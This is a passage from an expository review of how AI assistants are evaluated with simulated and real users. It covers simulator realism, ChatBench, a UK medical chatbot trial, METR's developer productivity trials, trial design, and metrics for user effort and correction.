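The two studies also had consistent findings about behaviour. Seshadri and colleagues found polite expressions in 39.2% of the simulated user's messages and 19.9% of people's. They also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the failures with simulated users and 62.2% of those with people. People misread their instructions or left things out, and an agent would gain little in tests with simulated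 users from being able to catch such mistakes.

### Giving the simulator a person to imitate

A simulator might do better if it had a particular person to imitate. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or document writing. GPT-4o extracted a profile of the person from each conversation, covering what they knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they dealt with the assistant. A simulated user with that profile then took on the same task. SWE-Together similarly bases its simulated users on recorded programmers.

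Profiles made the simulator more like people. In tutoring, people's messages averaged 16 words, while the simulator's averaged 90 without a profile and 24 with one. An LLM judge rated the assistants in the simulated conversations, and Dou and colleagues compared its ratings with people's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

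Writing style alone had little effect on the correlation. In tutoring, the most useful part of the profile was interaction style, such as how often the person asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. This is another reason not to give much weight to the low style scores in the User-Sim Index.

But each profile came from the same conversation whose rating the simulation had to reproduce. If a profile describes someone as giving curt, dissatisfied feedback, that person may have been reacting to a bad assistant, in which case the profile gives the simulator a hint about the rating. A fairer test would take the profile from a person's conversation with one assistant and predict how that person would rate another.

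Another approach is to train a model to write as a user. General-purpose models are trained to be helpful and thorough, which makes them poorly suited to playing an impatient customer. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or to sound more human, and none scored near the top. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write the user's side of a conversation, scored 62.0. It included nearly twice as many names, order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

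The agent's success rates with these four models were below the human baseline. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, and the low index scores support that explanation. The models' small size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 69.5. HumanLike-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to sound more human, scored 59.8. These results all come from customer-service tasks with many details to track, and UserLM may do better in open-ended chat. Training on people's conversations in the setting under test may also work better, as it did for a simulator in the ChatBench study.

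### Can simulated users still rank assistants correctly?

Defenders of simulated users can accept most of these findings and reply, as defenders of complete requests do, that inflated scores may still rank the assistants correctly.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues could test this, because people in both studies talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the ranking of simulators stayed roughly the same, but they did not recruit people to talk to this second agent.

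SimulatorArena is more relevant, since its participants used nine assistants. Its correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 are good support for the defenders, with some reservations. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 groups, each combining an assistant with a level of difficulty or a type of document, so some of a simulator's correlation can come from getting the difficulty right, even if it ranks the assistants incorrectly. In document writing, people rated all the assistants similarly except the Phi-3 models, which were so much weaker that a mediocre simulator could identify them.

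Assistants of similar quality are harder to rank. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, 17 of the assistants scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for their conversations about documents. A ranking based on such small differences means little, whether the users are simulated or human.

Chen and colleagues provide some indirect support. On 100 TurnFlow scenarios, replacing the language model inside their simulator changed each assistant's pass rate by at most four points. A change of that size is too small to reverse the order of the best model in their main results (59.6%) and the worst (42.9%), but it could reorder the five of the nine models that scored between 49.8% and 52.9%. Simulators that produce similar results may also share the same faults. If they all give the order number without being asked, an assistant that never asks for it will have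 too high a pass rate with every one of them.

Simulated users could misrank assistants mainly because assistants differ in how well they cope with difficult users. In τ²-bench, moving from no user to a simulated user whom the agent had to guide lowered o4-mini's score by seven points more than GPT-4.1's. Replacing simulated users with people may also affect agents unequally. The failures that Seshadri and colleagues examined suggest that simulation mostly tests whether an agent carries out a clear request correctly, which favours agents that are good at this over agents that are good at sorting out a muddled request. In at least one case, a medical experiment, simulated patients failed to predict how real people would do.

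Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking holds. The cost of the human tests depends on how close the agents' success rates are. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 conversations per agent. At around $6 a conversation, roughly what Dou and colleagues paid, that is under $500 per agent. Distinguishing 60% from 65% takes nearly 1,500 conversations per agent, or about $9,000. Testers will be most tempted to rely on simulated users alone when differences are this small, but a bias in the simulator could easily be larger than five points.

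## The case for experiments with people

Complete requests, divided tasks and simulated users are all indirect ways to test how much an assistant helps people, which testers could measure directly. Supporters of experiments with people argue that an assistant's value is what it adds to its users' work, so they would measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the assistant and without it.

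These researchers also claim that standalone scores do not predict assisted scores. Testers can check this only by measuring both on the same tasks. Standalone scores may predict how models rank when assisting people but not how high the assisted scores are, or the reverse.

### A weak model that helped as much

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) was an early statement of this view. Its framework, HALIE, records an *interaction trace*, the sequence of everything on the user's screen and everything the user does, such as typing or clicking. This let the researchers score the process as well as the final product, and they also asked users for their opinions. They collected 1,015 traces from five tasks: social conversation, quiz questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors.

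In the quiz, 342 people answered half of their questions with one of four models from the GPT-3 generation and half without help. People using TextDavinci did best overall, getting 69% right, compared with 48% to 54% for the other three models. But users of TextBabbage, a much smaller model with the worst accuracy by itself, scored highest on nutrition. On US foreign policy, people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci, even though Jumbo did worst alone and Davinci did best.

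Lee, Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals were in the minority. Each subject in the quiz had only six questions, so one or two could have decided the models' order. People also adapted to the models by including the answer options in their prompts more often as the quiz went on, especially with TextBabbage. This may have made up for some of TextBabbage's weakness.

In the metaphor task, people changed TextDavinci's suggestions least, but they finished faster and with fewer requests when they used Davinci.

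### Exam questions as conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested the claim on a larger scale. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. They recruited 650 people online. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the people had to attempt each of the nine questions before they could open the chat.

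The researchers turned a question into a conversation by showing it to the person and letting them type whatever they liked to the chatbot. They blocked copying and pasting because people with a question of their own usually haven't written it down.

Each model also answered every question 50 times in several formats. In the letter-only formats, the model had to reply with A, B, C or D. In the free-text format, it could reply at any length, and another model then picked out its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models in the free-text format and for people who could open the chat immediately.

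| Subject | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral judgement | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

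When the model was tested alone, its free-text scores differed from the accuracy of people using it by an average of 10 percentage points. Its letter-only scores, the kind many leaderboards use, differed by 21 points. About half of that larger gap therefore came from the letter-only format, which people don't use in chat.

GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone and by 9 points when people used them. It still led in every subject. A company choosing between the two from the standalone scores would have picked the better model but overestimated how much more it would help users.

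For individual questions, the correlation between standalone and assisted accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been around 0.9 if the two differed only by chance. When they accounted for how well people did on each question without assistance, the correlation rose to 0.63. That still leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, so standalone scores predict assisted scores, but not well.

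The conversations suggest why. The person repeated the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. When a person got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself, the model had given the right answer in 36% of the conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in the rest. Often the person had asked a related question that left out something essential. But people also gained from the chat, as those who had to try the question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after the conversation and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

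### Can the pair do more than either one?

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty and separately estimates each person's ability alone and with AI. They found that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. They argue that people were not simply copying, since Llama alone scored 39%, below the 55.5% that people scored unaided.

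That 39% appears to be a letter-only score. If we weight ChatBench's subjects by their number of questions, Llama gets 39% in that format but about 64% in free text. GPT-4o gets 71% in the letter-only format, which is the figure Riedl and Weidmann report, and 87% in free text. On the free-text scores, Llama alone did better than unaided people, and GPT-4o alone did better than people who used it. The models clearly helped people, but the evidence that people and models achieved more together than either could alone is weaker than it looks. Riedl and Weidmann also report gains on questions that the model could not solve by itself, and that analysis would be worth repeating with free-text scores.

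Earlier experiments often found that a good model did worse when working with people than alone. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, people with AI 69% of the time and AI alone 73% of the time. A manager deciding whether to give staff the AI would care about the 14-point gain over people alone, while one deciding whether to keep staff on the task would care about the 4-point loss compared with AI alone.

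### Training a simulator on these people

Chang and colleagues also used their data to improve a simulated user, which had made too few of the mistakes that people make. They trained GPT-4o on the conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. Across these 159 questions, training raised the correlation between the simulated user's accuracy and that of real people from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama.

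For Llama, though, the free-text score alone had a correlation of 0.61 with people's accuracy, so the trained simulator was hardly better at predicting that accuracy than a test with no user. The gain was larger for GPT-4o, where the free-text correlation was 0.49. The training and test conversations also involved the same two models, so the experiment can't show whether the simulator would predict how well people do with a new model.

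### Ten medical scenarios

The strongest evidence for experiments with people comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice.

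Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control arm, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each of the four arms produced 600 answers.

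When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

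Bean and colleagues write on their website that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. Their trial supports this claim for naming conditions, but it found no significant difference for deciding what to do. With 600 answers per arm, the trial would often have missed a difference smaller than about eight percentage points in either direction.

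The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% also calls for some caution because wrong guesses weren't penalized, so a longer list of conditions had a better chance of including a right one. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have listed more. The choice of action avoids this problem because everyone had to pick one of five actions, and the gap there was about 12 points.

### Where the right answer got lost

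Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, about 26 points of the loss occurred because the model didn't name a relevant condition. At least another 34 points were lost because people read a correct suggestion but left it out of their answer.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out some of the information needed for a diagnosis, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never described where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

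Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as inconsistency in the model. The models also made clear mistakes, such as recommending an Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

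Choosing among the models' suggestions was just as hard. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

In ChatBench, most of people's errors arose earlier, when the model failed to give them the right answer. The multiple-choice options may explain the difference, since someone who sees four possible answers can recognise the right one when the model gives it, while a patient has no such list.

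These losses also weaken the argument that the trial's results are a reason to let the model decide alone. The models scored 94.9% on descriptions written by doctors, which contained all the relevant facts. A patient at home can't supply such a description without already knowing which symptoms matter.

### What exams and simulated patients missed

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

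They also replaced the participants with a patient simulated by GPT-4o in 300 conversations. The simulated patient chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than people did. It was also far too consistent, with all ten runs right or all ten wrong on the choice of action for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

The simulated patient was poor even at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. Its scores for choosing an action were only weakly related to people's, and its scores for naming conditions were not related at all. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship remains possible. The researchers also used an existing prompt for their simulated patient, whereas Chang and colleagues trained theirs on real conversations. The trial is therefore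 stronger evidence against simulated patients of this kind than against simulation in general.

The standalone scores were no better for ranking the models. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, but people using either model did about as well as the control group.

### Developers on their own projects

Researchers choose the tasks in experiments that use exam questions or medical scenarios. For its first trial, in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead had 16 experienced developers list tasks from their own open-source projects. The developers expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune (2026) recounts. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

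That result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

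Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, an average saving of 31%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%, however carefully they randomise the rest.

Other problems added to the uncertainty. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Some had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

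A blogger's reanalysis fits this explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers could predict which of their submitted tasks AI would speed up more, they could probably do the same for the tasks they withheld. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%, but the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high.

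### Control groups that already use AI

People who agree to work without AI may still end up using it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers. Participants may also use an assistant after hours or share what they learn with someone in the other group. Any of these would make the groups more alike, so the assistant would look less useful than it is.

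In the medical trial, the control group's surveys showed little use of language models, and AI summaries were still uncommon in search results when the researchers collected their data in 2024. A repeat in late 2026 would have a very different control group, even with the same instructions.

*Cyborg evals* proposes dropping control groups that work without AI and instead comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next one. This suits a company deciding whether to upgrade, and hardly anyone would refuse to take part. But it can't show how much AI contributes in total, and if both generations make people overlook the same kind of mistake, the comparison won't detect that harm.

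The right control group depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A health service that wants to offer patients a chatbot should compare it with whatever patients use now, including AI summaries. Researchers who want to know how AI as a whole affects people's work still need some participants who work without it. METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers can't select. It also considers assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks but would probably lead more developers to refuse to take part.

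### Old models and newer trials

Trials are slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026, after newer models had replaced all three they tested. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether users will benefit. METR's two trials show how much a result can change in a year.

Better models should reduce some of the losses in the medical trial. A current assistant could ask whether a headache came on suddenly and present one likely diagnosis with clear reasons instead of several loose suggestions. But the user still has to give truthful answers and act on the advice.

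*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much better result from a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Students with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it. If each student worked on three cases, as the percentages imply, the gap on the other two averaged about 25 percentage points.

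Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis makes sense. The unaided students also had little chance of diagnosing a rare disease. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model can help people with some training. It doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem for the public, or that students with the model did as well as the model alone.

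Qualified doctors can also answer more accurately with a model's help and still trust it too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in a comparison of doctors' unaided and assisted answers.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios about how urgently a patient needs care. They were responding to a report that ChatGPT Health had underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. That test had required ChatGPT Health to choose a lettered answer and discouraged it from asking questions, so they also sent the models messages written as a patient might write them. But no patients read the replies and decided what to do, the step at which performance fell the most in the earlier trial.

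The claim that newer models have closed the gap therefore still needs a direct test. The simplest test would be to repeat the medical trial with the same scenarios but with a current assistant in its ordinary interface, since Bean and colleagues have published the scenarios and data.

### Paid volunteers, small samples and cost

A participant paid £2.25 to imagine a headache isn't in pain or afraid, as a real patient might be. Real patients might take more care over their answers, or less if they panic, and they can notice new symptoms, which a participant with a written scenario can't. ChatBench offered 10 cents per correct answer, and a pilot found that this raised accuracy by about three points. That suggests participants were already making some effort, though such a small bonus can't reproduce the stakes of a real illness.

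Developers in METR's trials didn't have to play a role, because they did work they cared about. But caring about the work also gave them a reason to keep some tasks out of the trial. Researchers can prevent that by setting the tasks themselves, but this makes the trial somewhat less realistic, so neither kind of trial can replace the other.

Small samples matter less when the effect is large. The difference between 77.5% and 32.4% is clear with 68 students, whereas METR's study of 57 developers did not establish whether AI saved any time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot for trials of dangerous skills, argues that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than aim for statistical power. That is reasonable for finding out why users fail, but a buyer or regulator who wants to know whether an assistant helps at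 all still needs a trial large enough to answer that question.

Payments to participants can be low. The medical trial paid people £2.25 each, less than £3,000 in total, and ChatBench's main study paid at most about $4,100. These totals leave out the researchers' time, the doctors who wrote the scenarios and the recruitment platform's fees. Trials with skilled professionals cost much more. Even so, according to a post on METR's website about lessons from a biology trial, finding capable staff, especially to run operations, is a bigger obstacle than money (METR, 2026). The post recommends a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, because careful long-term studies don't fit companies' release schedules.

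### Designing a trial

A trial should have one arm for the alternative people would really use, one for the assistant under test and, if the decision is about an upgrade, one for the current assistant. Running the model alone on the same tasks costs little more and gives a standalone score for comparison. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes a similar design for real software problems, comparing people alone, AI alone, people working alongside AI, and people who hand work to AI and return to it later. Separating the last two matters now that agents can run for hours without supervision.

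Researchers need fewer people if each participant does some tasks with the assistant and some without, because each person serves as their own control. But participants may hold tasks back, or carry over what they learn from one condition to the other. Researchers should fix the list of tasks before assigning them and include abandoned tasks in the analysis. Where colleagues share their work, researchers should assign whole teams rather than individuals.

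Participants should resemble the intended users, including in their experience with AI. Testing how well participants work alone is not enough. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI is unrelated to how well they work alone. A small forecasting study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), found that reasoning ability predicted accuracy without AI but not success with it.

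Ten scenarios can show that a problem exists, but they give only a rough estimate of how common it is, and having more people do the same ten tasks would not fix this. Riedl and Weidmann illustrate the risk with an older study in which people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. When they treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the result no longer held for the logical reasoning task. Researchers can draw tasks from records of real use and leave some of them as vague as people's own requests. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials. Their paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), recommends shared libraries of tasks so that each team doesn't have to start again.

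Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any results. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that they often have to choose between the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, which have many causes besides the assistant, and those that are easiest to trace to the assistant but may matter little to patients. For the museum memo, a trial might record whether the director accepts it, how many errors it contains and how long the manager spends on it, including checking.

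*Blinding.* Participants will know whether they have an assistant, but they need not know which one. The three model arms in the medical trial used the same interface for this reason. Graders should not know which arm a piece of work came from.

Researchers should use the same version of the model throughout the trial, since an update halfway through would combine data from two different products. They should also keep the full conversations. Bean and colleagues needed these records to find where the losses occurred.

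*Analysis.* *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that new claims about AI's effects require a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real effect then takes about 70% more participants. It also recommends that researchers state the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect in a single claim. For the medical trial, that claim might be that among UK adults who each responded to one or two of ten written scenarios between August and October 2024, the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13) for those assigned to use their ordinary sources as for those assigned to use one of three language models.

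## Result, effort or satisfaction: what should be scored?

Suppose two assistants each help the museum manager write a memo, and the director accepts both versions. The manager sends two messages to the first assistant and six to the second, three of them to fix mistakes. A test that scores only the memo rates the assistants equally, while a count of her corrections puts the first one ahead. In a survey, she might still choose the second because she liked its manner.

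Testers can score the final result, the effort the user put in, or the user's own judgement of the help. The choice matters because these measures often give different results. For instance, when people chatted with τ-bench's customer-service agent, they thought most of the conversations that failed the database check had succeeded.

### Counting corrections in SWE-Together

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score result and effort separately. They started from 11,260 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, about half of them from SWE-chat, and turned 109 into tasks that a new agent can attempt. Each task restores the project's files as they were and opens with the user's original request.

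From then on, a language model plays the user. After each agent turn, the simulator receives a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or stays silent, which is the default. Its instructions list what the original user wanted and the circumstances in which that user spoke up. If the original user complained about a missing test and the new agent writes the test unprompted, the simulator should not make that complaint.

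Wu, Zhao and colleagues score the result against a rubric, a weighted list of what the finished code should do. A model writes the rubric for each task, and the researchers freeze it before any agent attempts the task so that the criteria can't shift to suit a particular solution. A judge inspects and runs the agent's code, decides which items it meets and adds up their weights. The run passes if the total is at least 0.85. For example, if three items have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent that misses only the last one scores 0.8 and fails.

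To measure effort, another model labels the simulated user's messages. A *correction* states that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A *nudge* only hints at a problem. New requirements, neutral questions and approval do not count.

> User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

In the original museum session, the message about the grant would count as 1. The pension figure would add another 1 if the labelling model classified it as saying the draft was wrong, although the assistant could not have known the figure. The director's change of plan and the request for a single page are new requirements, so they add nothing. If the manager had also asked "Is that total right?", the nudge would have raised the score from 2 to 2.2. The formula doesn't count the time she spent showing the draft to the finance officer, which probably took longer than typing the figure.

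Seven models attempted every task twice, using the same software to read and edit files.

| Model | Runs passed | User Correction | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

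The correlation between pass rate and User Correction is −0.92, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less steering. Much of that correlation comes from the models at the top and bottom of the table. The four models ranked second to fifth all scored between 1.53 and 1.59 on User Correction, and among them the ones that passed more runs needed slightly more correction. The correlation is also partly built into the measure, because the simulated user complains when the work is going badly, which is also when it is more likely to fail.

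Wu, Zhao and colleagues wanted to distinguish agents that reach the same result with different amounts of help, but these averages show almost no such cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tie on both measures and differ mainly in speed. A buyer who already had the pass rates would learn little more from User Correction. Its average also includes failed runs, so it does not show how many corrections the successful runs needed.

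The result score also partly measures how the agent worked. Code from the original sessions passed on only 78% of the 93 tasks for which it was available. About 35% of the rubric items it missed concerned the process, such as answering a question or diagnosing a bug before editing, which finished code can't show.

### How real the simulated programmer is

To check the simulator, four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), which is consistent with guessing.

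This is better than most simulated users have done, and basing each one on a particular person's session probably helped. But the annotators judged whether a session looked real, and a simulated user can look real while being more patient than the programmer it stands for. On a weighted measure, the simulated users conveyed just under three-quarters of what the original users had asked for.

They also can't interrupt an agent in the middle of a turn, edit a file or look at a screen. In one session that Baumann and colleagues reproduce, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. A simulator that reads only text might have accepted the agent's report, which would have lowered User Correction.

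### One session in a hundred

The 109 tasks are 0.97% of the sessions that Wu, Zhao and colleagues started with. They kept sessions with several genuine user messages and actual edits, in public and reasonably mature projects. They dropped sessions in which the human had written most of the final change, and those whose main product depended on something outside the project's files, as in sorting bug reports, deploying software or using private credentials. Finally, they kept only sessions whose outcome they could check on their own machines.

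In most of the remaining tasks, the programmer has a clear goal and the agent writes the code. A task can include requests to explain existing code, which are common in SWE-chat, but explanation can't be its main purpose. Open-ended design work gets little coverage. The rule about human-written changes may also remove some of the most laborious sessions, because it would exclude those in which the programmer gives up on the agent and writes the code by hand.

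Strict filtering makes the scores more reliable for the tasks that remain. But neither 63% nor 1.38 applies to coding sessions in general, and the benchmark can't show whether the same models would lead on the other 99%.

### Putting a price on effort

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines result and effort in one score. In its 72 tasks, an agent must fix bugs for a simulated user who may begin with a vague complaint or a wrong guess about the cause. Tests run after every turn.

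> score = (K + 1 − k) ÷ K if all tests pass, and 0 otherwise

K is the maximum number of turns and k is the number used. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn, so a clarifying question lowers the score less than a failed attempt does. With a limit of eight turns, a fix on the first turn scores 1, a fix on the third scores 0.75 and a fix on the eighth scores 0.125.

The ranking of the 11 agents depends on how many turns they get. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn, 31.9%. GPT-6-Astra had solved the most by the eighth turn, 81.9%, but came fourth on the combined score, which counts a fix on the eighth turn as an eighth of a fix on the first. Claude Opus 5 came first on that score, averaging 2.99 turns to Fable's 3.14. This weighting may suit someone with many trivial bugs, but a developer whose payment system is down would willingly send seven more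 messages to get it fixed.

The teams also disagree about how to judge the result. SWE-Together relies mainly on a model's judgement because fixed tests can reject good code that works differently from the original. Wu, Luo and colleagues object that a model may accept code that doesn't work. They treat test results as the main evidence, but let a judge adapt and rerun a test that rejects a valid solution.

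Turns are a crude unit of effort, since a message can be one word or a page. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, count tokens instead, the word fragments that models read and write:

> cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × assistant's tokens

The assistant's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing, so a user who writes 200 tokens and receives 1,000 has an effort score of 700. Among completed travel-planning sessions with top marks for quality, effort scores ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference. Scoring only the finished plan would give all these sessions the same mark. The range compares only the two most extreme sessions, though, and some people may have wanted more complicated trips.

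Whether more effort went with better results depended on the task. When people worked with an agent on a summary of related research, longer sessions tended to produce better summaries (a correlation of 0.55). When they made a chart from a dataset, the better sessions tended to be shorter. Imai and colleagues therefore compare each session only with others on the same task. They express quality and effort as standard deviations from the task's average, then subtract effort from quality. In sessions with high scores, the assistant asked probing questions earlier and the user spent less effort on repairs. Users' own ratings did not reliably match these scores.

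Weighting quality and effort equally is as much an assumption as the penalty UserSWE sets for each turn. Imai and colleagues tried other weights and other measures of effort, and their main findings held. But a reply's token count is the same whether the user studied it or skimmed it.

### Why behavioural signals mislead

Companies rarely have a rubric for each customer's task, so they look for signs of trouble in users' behavior, such as trying again or leaving. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2027) examines such signals in Adobe Express, a design tool whose users can search a gallery of templates or ask an AI assistant. Both draw on the same search system.

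In August 2026, chat users reformulated their requests more often than gallery users (44.4% against 33.1%), but Liang and colleagues conclude that most reformulation in chat refines the output. A chat user may type "make it bluer" in response to a finished design, whereas someone who types a second gallery query usually didn't like the templates on offer. The higher rate therefore doesn't by itself show that chat is the worse product.

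Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the fact that most chat messages never trigger a search. They don't report how many reformulations followed a good design. A user who writes "Make it bluer" may love the design or barely tolerate it.

Abandonment is also hard to interpret. In Adobe's logs, the abandonment rate for chat was 59.5%, but when people leave the chat to export a design, the export is logged under a different session. Some users counted as giving up had therefore got what they wanted. The share of chat sessions with a "meaningful action" ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions qualified.

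Liang and colleagues propose giving every search an identifier and attaching it to whatever the user later does with the results. They would also separate a repeated search from a request to change the output, and report unknown outcomes as unknown. Adobe had not yet put the identifiers in place, so their figures can't show how well the proposal works.

*TRACE* (2026), another system for monitoring agents, still counts abandonment, like a thumbs-down, as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction. In Adobe's logs, that rule would mark users as dissatisfied when they had left to export a finished design.

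### Dissatisfaction that users do not state

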